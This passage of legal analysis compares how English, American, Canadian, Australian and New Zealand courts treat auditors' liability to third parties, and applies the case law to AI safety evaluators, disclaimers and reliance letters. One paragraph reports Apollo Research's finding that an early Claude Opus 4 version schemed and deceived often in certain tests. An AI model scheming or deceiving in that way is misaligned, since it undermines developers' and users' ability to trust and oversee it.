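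### The auditors who said nothing

A Scottish company went into receivership in 1998 owing Royal Bank of Scotland about £13m. Its lending agreement had required it to send the bank its audited accounts. The bank alleged that the auditors, Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, had carelessly missed a fraud concealed in the accounts.

To decide whether the company could carry on trading, the auditors had to consider whether the bank would keep lending, and so they learned about the agreement. They had not prepared the accounts for the bank, but according to *Royal Bank of Scotland plc v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, a digest of the 2002 ruling, Lord Macfadyen held that the bank didn't need to prove that the auditors intended it to rely on the accounts. The auditors knew that it would, and they could have disclaimed responsibility.

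An appeal court agreed in 2005. Macdonald (2007), in *Alice in Wonderland (or how to extract millions from auditors)*, points out that this was only a preliminary ruling on the law and that the bank still had to prove its facts. He adds that the court treated the absence of a disclaimer as relevant.

An AI evaluator could be in the same position if it asked how a developer would pay for next year's safety team and received a loan agreement requiring the developer to send every evaluation to its bank. *Bannerman* suggests that the evaluator should then disclaim responsibility to the bank. But the case may go too far in treating knowledge that a third party will rely on a report as enough to create a duty of care. English courts aren't bound by it, and in *Playboy Club* Lord Sumption required the statement's known purpose to include the third party's reliance.

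The accountancy profession reacted quickly. In January 2003 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales recommended that its members add a standard disclaimer to their audit reports, and lawyers now call this a Bannerman clause. A rival body disagreed. ACCA's *The Use of Disclaimers in Audit Reports* warns that blanket disclaimers devalue a report, and notes that US regulators do not accept them in audit reports filed there. (The same factsheet opens by declining "any responsibility for any loss occasioned by reliance on the contents".)

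### Barclays and the hotel auditors

Barclays lent money to the Von Essen hotel group under a £250m facility. Grant Thornton audited the group in 2006 and 2007 and produced reports that no statute required. Barclays said that two of the group's employees had overstated its finances and that Grant Thornton had carelessly missed this. When the group collapsed, Barclays claimed more than £50m from Grant Thornton.

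Both reports contained a Bannerman clause. Brick Court Chambers' *Grant Thornton granted summary judgment on auditors' negligence claim* (2015) describes this as the first case on whether such a clause in an auditor's report was lawful. Mr Justice Cooke dismissed the claim without a trial.

He treated the disclaimer as one of the facts that showed whether Grant Thornton had assumed responsibility. According to Estates Gazette's *Barclays Bank plc v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, he asked what a reasonable person in Barclays' position would have understood when it finally relied on the reports. Each report was two pages long, and the clause was clear. Both sides had expected Barclays to rely on the reports, but Grant Thornton had told Barclays that it would do so at its own risk.

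Cooke J then applied the 1977 Act and found the clause reasonable between "two sophisticated commercial parties". Barclays knew that auditors often avoided responsibility to outsiders, and that Grant Thornton did so, so it should have expected such a clause.

A bank that deployed an AI model after reading a similar disclaimer would probably lose for the same reasons. The delivery company has a better argument, and CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report* accepts that consumers and small businesses may be able to challenge such clauses. The AI industry also has no standard clause like the accountants', which had been familiar for years when Barclays sued. A deployer is less likely to expect a disclaimer in an evaluation, so the evaluator would need to make it prominent.

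### Emails sent after the disclaimer

A disclaimer may not cover the evaluator's later work. In *Amathus Drinks v EAGK* (2023), buyers agreed to acquire a company at a price that depended on accounts drawn up after completion. The accountants, EAGK, prepared those accounts and sent the buyers a certificate that would fix the price. The buyers later alleged that a fraud had made them overpay by between £348,000 and £480,000.

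EAGK relied on a Bannerman clause in its engagement terms with the company, but the court refused to dismiss the negligence claim before trial. Travers Smith's *Auditors' disclaimer dodged, for now* explains that EAGK had emailed the buyers directly while working on the accounts, in terms suggesting that it saw itself as supporting their team. It had also addressed the certificate to them. The decision came from a Master, a junior High Court judge, and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits *ADT*, where an auditor took on responsibility at a meeting. An evaluator that disclaims responsibility and later reassures a customer by email may have undone its disclaimer.

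A narrowly drafted letter can also leave the report itself uncovered. ERF's auditors insisted on "hold harmless" letters before letting MAN's advisers see the audit working papers. The recipients agreed not to blame the auditors for the consequences, but CMS notes that the judge read the letters as covering information from the working papers and not the audit report. The auditors won on other grounds. An evaluator that shares its raw test logs under a similar letter should check that the letter also covers the finished report.

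### Reports with a list of permitted readers

A restricted-use report states who may rely on it and for what purpose. SOC 2 reports are the most familiar example in the software industry. The AICPA's standard wording limits their use to the service company and specified outsiders, such as current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators, who know enough about the service and its controls to understand the findings. Companies usually ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A company that wants a report it can post on its website can commission a SOC 3 report, which is less detailed and has no such restriction.

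The restriction works well against an investor who obtains a leaked copy. But it may strengthen a prospective customer's claim, because the accountant has named prospective customers as permitted users of the report. In England, that would help the customer show that it belonged to an identifiable class. Permission to use a report is still not a promise to compensate users if it is wrong, so a careful accountant adds a separate sentence about responsibility.

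In *Omega Trust Co Ltd and another v Wright Son & Pepper*, reported in Estates Gazette, valuers gave a lender a retyped copy of an earlier property valuation, marked as being for that lender's purpose "only". The lender had brought in a second lender without the valuers' knowledge. The Court of Appeal held that the disclaimer was reasonable between commercial parties and protected the valuers against the second lender. A deployer that relies on another customer's copy of an evaluation would have the same problem.

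### The wording of published AI evaluations

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report is open about its limits. METR was "not able to directly verify" Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown, though it considered them material to its assessment. It interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's written answers, one of which Anthropic had already corrected. Anthropic first reported negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning, but when METR asked for details, it looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

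These caveats show readers how strong the evidence is, which makes it unreasonable to treat the unverified estimates as facts that METR had established. They would be no defence if METR had miscopied a result that it said it had checked. Neither the caveats nor anything else in the review disclaims responsibility to readers. A claimant would quote METR's confirmation that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, "so that the public has some assurance" that the rest of the text was unaffected.

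Apollo Research, another evaluator, wrote something closer to professional advice. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic's system card of May 2025 quoted Apollo's conclusion that the model schemed and deceived so often in certain situations that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo was advising Anthropic on a single decision, whether to deploy that version. If Apollo had instead carelessly advised that the model was fit to deploy externally, Anthropic's customers could have argued that the advice concerned them too, and Apollo could not have answered that argument by pointing to the limits of its tests.

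Evaluators describe the limits of their work as scientists do, to stop readers from misinterpreting the results. They would need to add quite different wording to settle who bears the loss when a careful reader interprets a result correctly but the evaluator produced it carelessly.

### How an outsider can obtain rights

A third party that wants to rely on a report can ask the evaluator for a reliance letter, a short document in which the evaluator agrees that a named person may rely on the report for a stated purpose, usually with a cap on liability. If the recipient pays for the letter, or the parties sign it as a deed, it is a contract. Even without payment or a deed, the letter is strong evidence that the evaluator assumed responsibility.

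Lenders have long tried to get something similar from auditors by making loans conditional on the auditor's written acknowledgement that the bank may rely on the accounts. ACCA advises auditors to answer such requests, since silence may help the lender. It recommends that auditors who are willing to give a lender specific assurances do so under a separate engagement with its own agreed terms. It advises against sending a disclaimer to every possible lender, because a lender left off the list could argue that the auditor had accepted responsibility to it.

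A direct contract gives a deployer more than a reliance letter does, because the deployer can choose the tests instead of only gaining the right to rely on tests done for someone else.

The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 can give deployers a right to enforce the evaluator's promise without a separate document for each one. An outsider can enforce a term in someone else's contract if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and the parties did not intend to prevent enforcement. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. A developer could therefore have the evaluator promise reasonable care to "every business that buys a licence for version 3 during 2027", including businesses that don't yet exist.

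Under this route, the evaluator can generally use the same defences against the deployer that it has against the developer, including a cap on liability. The 1999 Act also prevents a deployer enforcing the evaluator's contractual promise of care from arguing that the cap is unreasonable under section 2(2) of the 1977 Act. The deployer could make that argument if it had its own contract with the evaluator or sued in tort.

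Under the 1999 Act, an evaluator can also rely on a clause in the developer's licence that protects it from claims by customers, even though the evaluator never signed the licence. The customer could still challenge that clause as unreasonable.

### Fraud

No disclaimer protects an evaluator from liability for its own fraud. The courts will not let someone lie to persuade another person to act and then use a disclaimer to keep the benefit. A victim of fraud also does not need to establish a duty of care, so *Caparo* is no defence.

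In a claim for deceit, the claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement, intended the claimant or a group including the claimant to act on it, and caused loss when the claimant did so. The defendant must also have known that the statement was false, not believed it, or not cared whether it was true. The House of Lords settled this last requirement in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus said that it had the right to use steam power, but it still needed official consent, which it failed to get. The directors were not liable in deceit because they had honestly believed the statement, however poor their reasons for believing it.

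In the invented example, nobody noticed that the staff had tested an older model, so this was carelessness, not deceit. Suppose instead that the lead researcher discovered the mistake but published the report unchanged the next day to meet a deadline. If she intended businesses to act on it, that would be deceit, even if she sincerely expected the newer model to pass. The same would apply to a researcher who suspected a mistake and signed without caring whether the report was true, but not to one who forgot to check.

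An evaluator can also commit deceit by exaggerating its work, for example by writing "We verified the developer's figures" when it knows that it only read them. METR's admission that it could not verify Anthropic's estimates would protect it from that accusation, although METR did not write the admission as a disclaimer.

### Two wordings for the delivery company

Suppose the evaluator's report on the stopping tests had begun like this:

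> We publish these results to help businesses decide whether to let the model control stock systems and machinery. The model reliably stops when told.

The delivery company would now have a real case. The evaluator has identified a class of readers, the decision they face and the finding that matters to that decision. The company would still have to deal with *Scullion* and explain why a business didn't arrange its own tests, but it would no longer be just one anonymous visitor to a website. If it won, it could seek the whole £3m, subject to any reduction for its own carelessness.

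Now suppose the report had begun differently:

> We prepared this report for the developer, to help it decide whether to release version 3. We accept no responsibility to anyone else. Businesses that wish to rely on our findings may ask us for a reliance letter.

The company would probably recover nothing unless it had asked for the reliance letter. It could argue that the notice was unreasonable towards a firm with a dozen office staff, but the evaluator would answer that it had offered the letter as an alternative. The letter's price would then matter. After an earlier case about mortgage valuations, the Abbey National began to offer buyers a valuation for which the valuer accepted liability, at an extra £100 on a £20,000 house. Lord Templeman found it "hardly surprising" that few people took it, since the valuer did no additional work. A reliance letter at £5,000 would look like a real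 choice for a company risking £3m, but one at £200,000 would not.

If the company had paid for a letter with a £1m cap, it could recover £1m of its £3m loss, or more if it persuaded a court that the cap was unreasonable. The evaluator would also have to make sure the notice reached readers. If the developer copied the test results onto its website without the opening paragraph, the delivery company could say that nobody had told it about any restriction.

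## How American and Commonwealth courts draw the line

*Caparo* binds English judges but has no authority in California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all based. If a London fund sued METR in England, the judge might not apply English law. The usual starting point in a cross-border claim is the law of the country where the loss occurred, and lawyers can dispute where a fund loses money on shares listed in New York.

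American law on this subject varies by state. For purely financial loss, New York has the narrowest of the main rules, many states follow a broader one drafted by the American Law Institute, and New Jersey once had the broadest.

### New York

Benjamin Cardozo wrote both of New York's founding decisions. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (New York Court of Appeals, 1922), a merchant sold 905 bags of beans at a price that depended on their certified weight. It hired public weighers, told them who the buyers were and asked them to send the buyers a copy of the certificate. The beans weighed 11,854 pounds less than the certificate stated, so the buyers overpaid by $1,261.26. Cardozo held that the weighers owed the buyers a duty of care because the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction".

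Nine years later, in the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), he refused to extend that duty to auditors. The auditors of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co, had certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of just over $1m. They gave Stern 32 numbered copies, knowing that it would show them to banks and other lenders. Stern was actually insolvent. One of its employees had entered about $707,000 of invented sales in the ledger, and the auditors had not checked them. Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern before, asked for a certified balance sheet, lent in reliance on it and lost its money.

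Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but he took away the jury's award of $187,576.32. He feared that a single slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Unlike the weighers, who had served one buyer in one sale, the auditors had served Stern, which could show the certificate to anyone for any purpose.

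Cardozo ordered a new trial in *Ultramares* on whether the auditors had committed fraud, though lawyers remember the case as a victory for auditors. The auditors had certified, as a fact they knew for themselves, that the balance sheet matched Stern's books. He thought that people who certify something as fact without knowing whether it is true can be liable for deceit, even if they believe it.

"We tested version 3" is the same kind of statement, because an evaluator can check in its own records which version it tested. In the invented example, where the staff tested an older version without noticing, an English claimant would struggle to prove deceit. A New York claimant could argue that the evaluator had claimed knowledge it didn't have. But a modern judge would probably want evidence of recklessness, such as proof that nobody had opened the test logs before signing.

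The New York Court of Appeals' *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (1985) turned Cardozo's distinction into a test. Before accountants can be liable in negligence to someone with whom they have no contract:

1. they must have known that the report was for a particular purpose;
2. they must have known the party who was meant to rely on it for that purpose; and
3. they must have done something that links them to that party and shows they understood it would rely on the report.

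The court decided two appeals together. In one, a group of finance companies alleged that Arthur Andersen knew its client was showing them the accounts, but they lost because Andersen had never dealt with them or prepared the accounts for that purpose. In the other, European American Bank said it had met its borrower's accountants throughout the loan to discuss the value of the borrower's stock and unpaid invoices, and the court let its claim go ahead.

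An AI evaluator could rely on this test even though it doesn't audit accounts. The New York Court of Appeals applied the requirement of a near-contractual relationship to defendants who weren't accountants in *Ossining Union Free School District v. Anderson* (1989), and to an engineering firm in *Sykes v RFD Third Ave. 1 Assoc., LLC* (2010). In *Sykes*, the buyers of a Manhattan flat complained that it was too cold in winter and too hot in summer. They had relied on statements about the heating and air conditioning in the sales documents, and they attributed those statements to the firm, which had designed the systems. The firm obviously knew that buyers would read the documents, but the claim failed because it did not know that these particular buyers existed.

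*Sykes* makes it harder for a deployer that receives an AI certificate in a sales pack to sue the evaluator in New York, because the evaluator would have to know who that particular deployer was. An English court might accept the seller's prospective customers as an identifiable class.

New York is also stricter about conversations between lenders and auditors. In *Sec. Pac. v. Peat Marwick*, a 1992 New York Court of Appeals case, a lender's vice-president telephoned the auditor after most of the work was done. According to *Economic Harm*, a chapter of an American casebook, the auditor replied at most that nothing untoward had come up. The judges rejected the lender's claim, reasoning that otherwise every lender would make the same call to get cheap insurance for its loans. In a case four years earlier, an accountant had sent the accounts to a creditor at the client's request, and the court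 still did not hold the accountant liable.

In England, ADT won £65m after one conversation with an auditor. An investor who phones an evaluator to ask whether it still stands by its stopping tests might therefore win a claim in London but lose it in New York.

### Section 552 and the known group

Almost half the states, according to *Economic Harm*, follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It covers people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in their business transactions. They must do so in the course of their business, profession or employment, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable only for losses suffered:

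- by a person, or one of a limited group, whom they intend to guide or know that their client intends to guide; and
- in a transaction that they intend to influence, or know that their client intends to influence, or in a substantially similar one.

The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) describes the Institute's illustrations. If a company tells its auditor that it needs an audit to get a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan, even if nobody named the bank. If the auditor agrees to the work on the understanding that only one named bank will see the report, it owes nothing to another bank that receives a copy. An auditor is also not liable to a supplier who was going to sell the company goods on credit but instead buys control of the company. An auditor who does an ordinary annual audit for no particular purpose generally owes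 no duty to outsiders, even though it knows that companies show such audits to lenders and investors.

The closest American match to *Caparo* is *Nycal v KPMG* (1998), a Massachusetts decision reproduced in *Economic Harm*. Nycal bought about 35% of Gulf Resources for $16m in cash and $18m in its own shares, after reading accounts that KPMG had audited. Gulf filed for bankruptcy two years later. KPMG had known that other companies were interested in taking over Gulf, but it did not learn of Nycal's purchase until a few days before completion. The court applied section 552 and dismissed the claim, because liability depends on what the auditor knows when it publishes the report. It added that "wilful ignorance" is no excuse, so an evaluator could not protect itself by refusing to listen when a developer tried to say who would receive the report.

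Section 552 gives the six investment funds in the earlier data room example a good claim, because the evaluator knew about both the funds and their decision. The deployer with the certificate from the sales pack also has a good argument, because the Institute's comments don't require the evaluator to know the deployer's name. But if thousands of businesses might receive the certificate, the evaluator will argue they are not a "limited group".

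METR might argue that it had no financial interest in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, because it did the work under an unpaid agreement. That argument is weak, since evaluating models is METR's profession. A better argument is that section 552 concerns guidance for business transactions, and a report written to tell governments and the public about catastrophic risk isn't obviously guidance for buying software or shares.

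In 2020 the Institute published a successor, section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on economic harm. Its limits on who can sue are almost the same, so it would probably not change the result for either the funds or the deployer.

### New Jersey's foreseeability rule

In 1971 the Rosenblum family, who ran catalogue showrooms in New Jersey, began merger talks with Giant Stores, a discount chain. Touche Ross audited Giant. The family sold their business for Giant shares, which became worthless after a fraud in Giant's accounts came to light.

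The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim against auditors in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). According to a law review note, *Rosenblum, Inc v Adler*, it was the first American court to make accountants liable at common law to some third parties merely because their reliance was reasonably foreseeable. The judges thought the threat of claims would make auditors more careful, and that auditors could buy insurance and pass on the cost.

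Even under this rule, the auditor owed a duty only to people who received the accounts from the company for its proper business purposes and relied on them for those purposes, as the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1998) later explained. A fund manager who got a copy elsewhere had no claim. In *Bily*, the Californian judges objected that this limit made the auditor's liability depend on how the client distributed the accounts, which the auditor cannot control. The objection is even stronger when a developer posts a report on its website, where anyone in the world can download it.

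New Jersey's legislature soon cut the rule back with a statute approved in March 1995, which NJCPA's *The Privity Law* describes as greatly narrowing which third parties could sue accountants. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court read the statute as an attempt to restore privity, meaning that a claimant generally needs a contract with the accountant or something close to one. The Gibbons Law Alert reports that an appeal court had thought it enough if the accountant learned during the audit that the claimant would rely on the audit. The Supreme Court disagreed and looked to what the accountant knew when agreeing to do the work.

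The statute protects accountants, so an evaluator that isn't one may still face New Jersey's more generous approach. In *Petrillo v Bachenberg*, another New Jersey case, decided in 1995, a lawyer selling land for a client combined pages from two reports on whether the soil drained well enough to build on. The buyer could read them as showing that the land had passed two tests out of seven, when it had passed two out of 30. The state's Supreme Court held that the lawyer owed the buyer a duty of care, although the buyer wasn't his client. If a developer or evaluator published only its better test runs, a claimant would probably cite the case.

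### The collapse of Osborne Computer

Osborne Computer Corporation made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. By autumn 1982 it was selling $10m worth a month and preparing to float on the stock market. To raise money in the meantime, it gave investors who lent to it or guaranteed its loans the right to buy shares cheaply later. Other investors bought shares outright. Robert Bily, a director of the company, paid its founder $1.5m for 37,500 shares.

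The accountancy firm Arthur Young approved Osborne's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68m, and gave the company 100 copies of its opinion. Production of Osborne's new model then fell behind, the company lost customers to IBM's computer, and it was bankrupt by September 1983. The investors' expert found more than 40 failings in the audit and calculated that the profit was really a loss of over $3m. Before the firm signed its opinion, one of its senior auditors had identified $1.3m of unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling Osborne's board about weaknesses in its controls, but his superiors did not tell the board.

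After a 13-week trial, the jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found it liable for professional negligence, and awarded the investors about $4.3m. The California Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to two.

Chief Justice Lucas, for the majority, distinguished negligence from negligent misrepresentation more sharply than English courts do. Only the client can sue an auditor for negligence in carrying out the audit. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation only if they belong to the group described in section 552. The jury must then consider whether a statement in the report was false and whether the claimant justifiably relied on it, not how well the auditor did the work in general.

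This could matter a great deal for AI evaluation. An evaluator might correctly report that a model stopped in 498 of 500 office tests, when a competent evaluator would have devised harder ones. The developer can complain that the work was poor, but a deployer in California would first have to find something false in the report.

### Why the Californian judges limited the duty

Lucas thought that liability to every foreseeable reader would be out of proportion to an auditor's fault. The client writes the accounts and decides who sees them, while the auditor gives an opinion that other professionals might disagree with. When the client fails, the auditor is often the only one left with money. Lucas also doubted that the audit had mattered much to Osborne's investors, who were excited about its growth and the coming flotation. He found it hard to believe that they would all have declined to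 invest if the accounts had shown a $3m loss.

He thought investors and lenders could protect themselves by investigating the company, commissioning their own audit or bargaining for better terms. He also doubted that wider liability would improve audits. If auditors expect a lawsuit whenever a client collapses, however careful they have been, they gain less from being careful and may avoid young industries where many companies fail.

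An AI evaluator could use most of this reasoning. METR's reviews of risk reports assess arguments that Anthropic wrote and rely on evidence that Anthropic largely supplied, and AI is a young industry. But the argument about self-protection is less convincing for deployers, because they need the developer's cooperation to test a model thoroughly.

Justice Kennard, dissenting, wrote that "an assurance with no legal recourse is essentially a hoax". She thought that only readers with good legal advice would realise how little an audit report promised them. Shore (2000), in *Watching the Watchdog*, also favours wider liability, and points out that auditors can spread the risk over many clients and negotiate higher fees if an audit proves harder than expected, though the point about fees does not apply to an evaluator that charges nothing.

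Lucas answered the worry about inexperienced readers by arguing that those who understand an audit report should also understand its limits, and those who don't understand it have no reasonable basis for relying on it. This argument works better for accounts than for some AI reports, because a shopkeeper with no technical training can understand "the model stops when told" but may not understand the report's limits.

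### California since 1992

California has allowed some claims that *Bily* seemed to bar. The complaint in *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014) was much like the one in *Sykes*. Homeowners said that careless design had left their homes unfit to live in for large parts of the year. A trial judge relied on *Bily* to dismiss their claim against the architects, who had made recommendations but not the final decisions. An appeal court revived the claim, and the California Supreme Court upheld that decision because the architects were the principal designers and had a much closer connection to the defect than an auditor has to a failed investment.

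An AI evaluator that only reports on someone else's model looks more like Arthur Young than like those architects. It would look more like the architects if it also redesigned the stop command for the developer and then certified its own work.

Credit rating agencies have had less success than auditors in defending these claims in California. The state's public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, invested $1.3bn in three funds that had top ratings and then collapsed in the financial crisis. It sued Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which argued that their ratings were protected free speech on a matter of public interest. An American AI evaluator would probably argue the same about a published safety report. In 2014 a state appeal court let the claim for negligent misrepresentation continue. Only a limited class of large institutions could buy these investments, so the ratings were not simply addressed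 to the general public. Standard & Poor's later settled for $125m and Moody's for $130m.

### Information supplied under a public duty

Section 552(3) sets a wider rule for anyone with a public duty to give information. That person is liable to everyone in the class the duty is meant to benefit, for losses in any transaction in which the duty is meant to protect them. The Institute's usual example is a public official, such as a clerk who supplies certified copies of records, but its comments extend the rule to private companies that the law requires to file information for the public's benefit.

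This looks promising for someone misled by an audit under the Illinois AI law. But the law requires the developer to commission and publish the audit, whereas the evaluator has chosen to take the job. A claimant could reply that the law also specifies what the evaluator's report must contain and requires the lead auditor to sign it. No court appears to have decided the question.

The claimant would also need to identify a transaction in which the law was meant to protect people like them. An investor would almost certainly fail, because the Illinois law's definition of loss excludes falls in share prices. A business deciding whether to connect a model to its payment systems would have a slightly better case if it lost money through a danger the law covers, such as a cyberattack. Outside Illinois, the rule itself may be in doubt. The judges in *Bily* adopted section 552's limits on who can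 sue but expressly declined to endorse the rest of the section.

Officials who receive a required report have a stronger position. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), California's Insurance Commissioner sued an insurance company's auditor, which argued that *Bily* protected it. The California Court of Appeal allowed the claim to continue because the auditor knew that the Commissioner would use the audit to supervise the insurer, much as the auditors in *Law Society v KPMG* knew how the Law Society would use their reports.

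### Illinois's protection for accountants

Section 30.1 of the Illinois Public Accounting Act limits the liability of accountants and firms licensed or authorised to practise under the Act. Except in cases of fraud or intentional misrepresentation, someone without a contract can sue them only if the accountants knew that a primary aim of their client was to benefit or influence that particular person. Accountants can limit their liability further by giving the client a written list of the people meant to rely on the work and sending a copy to everyone named. They are then liable only to those people and to anyone with whom they have a contract.

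METR is not an accountancy firm, so this protection does not cover it. A licensed firm that carried out an AI audit could argue that it was covered, because section 30.1 refers to "professional services", not only the auditing of accounts. Two evaluators could therefore make the same mistake in reports under the same AI law, and only the accountants would have a special defence. Legislators in the 1980s probably did not intend this.

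An evaluator outside section 30.1 isn't automatically liable. Illinois normally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, but it makes an exception for people whose business is supplying information to guide others in business transactions. An AI evaluator may well fall within that exception, but the claimant would still have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty.

*Rozny v Marnul* (1969) is the Illinois case that would worry an evaluator most. A surveyor drew a plan of a building plot for a developer and printed on it an "absolute guarantee for accuracy". Mr and Mrs Rozny later bought the property, relied on the plan to build a garage and driveway, and discovered that both encroached on their neighbour's land. They had never dealt with the surveyor, but the Illinois Supreme Court let them recover damages. It based its decision on the guarantee, the surveyor's knowledge that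 others would use the plan, and the small number of people who could lose money because of it.

A certifier that promises too much has given its own guarantee, and it knows that customers will see the certificate. But an inaccurate plan will normally lead only one household to build a garage in the wrong place, while hundreds of businesses could deploy the same certified model.

### Canada

In *Hercules Managements v Ernst & Young* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada reached the same result as *Caparo* through different reasoning. Shareholders in two related lending companies blamed careless audits for their losses. The court accepted that the auditors could foresee the shareholders' reliance and that the reliance was reasonable, which was enough for a provisional duty of care. It then rejected the duty because it would expose the auditors to indeterminate liability. That objection would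 not have applied if the shareholders had used the reports for their intended purpose, but the auditors had prepared them to help shareholders supervise the companies' managers, not choose investments.

The court put more emphasis on purpose in *Deloitte & Touche v Livent* (2017). Livent was a Toronto theatre company whose founders had falsified its accounts. After it collapsed, its receiver sued its auditor, Deloitte, on the company's behalf. Deloitte had helped with a press release meant to attract investors and had later approved the annual accounts. All seven judges agreed that Deloitte was not liable to Livent over the press release, because it had not taken on that work to help the company supervise its managers. By four to three, they held Deloitte liable over the audit, which did have that purpose, and it had to pay about C$40m.

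A Canadian court would probably treat an evaluator's documents separately in the same way. If a developer commissioned a private review for its board and a short letter for its customers, a customer who obtained the review could not rely on the letter's purpose to sue over a mistake in the review, and would have to find the mistake in the letter itself.

### Australia and the AAA rating

The High Court of Australia took a view close to *Caparo* in *Esanda Finance v Peat Marwick Hungerfords* (1997). Esanda had relied on a company's audited accounts when it lent money, and alleged that the auditors should have foreseen this. The court held that foreseeability wasn't enough and struck out that part of the claim. A lender would have a better case if the auditors had known that the accounts would go to it, or to a class that included it, for a purpose likely to lead to the loan.

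*Bathurst* is an example of a successful claim. In 2006 Standard & Poor's gave its highest rating, AAA, to complicated notes created by the bank ABN AMRO. The notes were a bet, made with borrowed money, that large companies would not default. Several local councils in New South Wales bought them and lost most of their money in the financial crisis. In 2012 the Federal Court found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. Among other mistakes, Standard & Poor's had accepted the bank's figure for market volatility without calculating its own.

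The agency did not know the councils' names, and the bank paid for the rating. But the agency knew that the bank wanted the rating to sell these notes, and that buyers would rely on it. The judge also gave weight to the councils' vulnerability, which in Australian law means their inability to protect themselves from the loss. They had no realistic way of checking the agency's mathematics. In 2014, an appeal court upheld the finding that the agency owed the councils a duty.

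AI certifiers should probably worry about this decision more than any other on financial loss. A seller pays for the certificate, supplies some of the evidence, and uses the result to persuade customers, most of whom can't check the product themselves because it is too complex. An evaluator that accepted a developer's figures without testing them, and did not say so, would be making much the same mistake as Standard & Poor's.

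The certifier's best answer is that the fixed quantity of notes limited what the agency could owe, whereas liability for a certificate has no built-in limit. *Bathurst* also would not help the investor who used a stopping test to value shares, because the councils relied on the rating for the decision it was meant to guide.

### New Zealand

Caparo's lawyers wanted the House of Lords to follow *Scott Group v McFarlane* (1978). The auditors of a New Zealand company had failed to notice that its accounts counted some assets twice. The company's shares were cheap compared with its assets, which made it an obvious takeover target, and Scott Group relied on the accounts when it bought the company. Two of the three appeal judges thought the auditors owed the bidder a duty of care, but one of those two thought Scott Group had not proved any loss, so it recovered nothing.

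Investors today could not safely rely on *Scott Group*. In *Boyd Knight v Purdue* (1999), New Zealand's Court of Appeal accepted that auditors owed a duty to people who invested through a prospectus containing their report, but the investors lost because they had not relied on the contents of the audited accounts. A deployer therefore has reason to read the evaluator's report and keep a record of doing so, instead of trusting a badge on a sales page.

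### The same two claimants under each rule

In the table, an investor buys shares after reading an evaluator's careless report on the developer's website. A small deployer buys the model after the developer's sales team sends it the same report. The evaluator knew that prospective customers would receive the report and use it to decide whether to buy the model, but did not know their names. The evaluator is not an accountant, and its report included no disclaimer. Both claimants relied on a false statement in the report, and both losses are purely financial.

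No court has decided either claim against an AI evaluator. An answer is called "settled" here if a leading decision about another profession clearly supports it, and a "prediction" if a judge could reasonably decide otherwise.

| Rule | Does the evaluator owe the investor a duty? | Does it owe the deployer a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| England (*Caparo*) | No (settled) | Arguable (prediction) |
| New York (*Credit Alliance*, *Sykes*) | No (settled) | No (settled) |
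| Section 552, as in California and Massachusetts | No (settled) | Probably, if the customers are a limited group (prediction) |
| New Jersey's original rule (*Rosenblum*) | Arguable, since the developer published the report (prediction) | Probably (prediction) |
| Illinois, outside the accountants' statute | Probably not (prediction) | Arguable (prediction) |
| Canada (*Hercules*, *Livent*) | No (settled) | Probably (prediction) |
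| Australia (*Esanda*, *Bathurst*) | No (settled) | Probably, if it could not check the result itself (prediction) |
| New Zealand (*Scott Group*, *Boyd Knight*) | Probably not (prediction) | Arguable (prediction) |

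## Whether evaluators should be liable to third parties

Most of the courts discussed so far would reject a claim by an investor who relied on an evaluator's public report, while some might let a deployer recover damages. Views on whether these results are good could still change the law, because an English judge facing a new kind of case may ask whether a duty would be fair, and a legislature could replace the judges' rules.

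### A £300,000 fee and £5bn of shares

The investor in the invented example bought £50m of shares and overpaid by £10m. Suppose 100 investors did the same after reading the same report.

| | One investor | 100 investors |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for the shares | £50m | £5bn |
| Overpayment | £10m | £1bn |
| Overpayment as a multiple of the £300,000 fee | 33 | 3,333 |

If one report in 1,000 led to a successful claim by all 100 investors, the average cost would be £1m per report before legal expenses, more than three times the fee.

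Anthropic sold about $81bn of shares in November 2026. If a careless evaluation had raised the price by only 1%, buyers would have overpaid by about $813m, more than 11 times the $71m in commitments that METR had raised over six months. Most buyers would struggle to prove that they had relied on an evaluation, but claims by a few large funds could still bankrupt a non-profit evaluator.

A developer that sells overpriced new shares keeps the extra money, so it is a better defendant than the evaluator unless it is insolvent or has a defence.

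In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the most advanced AI companies. They warn that auditors could face liability out of proportion to their fees and to their part in causing the harm. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion is most valuable. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which would benefit from protection from liability, but they are right that liability could far exceed an auditor's fees.

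### Free readers and cautious reports

An investor who can sue over a report they read for free has, in effect, free insurance. The evaluator would probably recover the cost through higher fees, and the developer would pass those on to its customers. A household paying £20 a month for a chatbot would then help to insure a fund buying £50m of shares. This objection to liability is weaker when the claimant is a deployer, who pays for the evaluation through the price of the product and would also benefit from the insurance.

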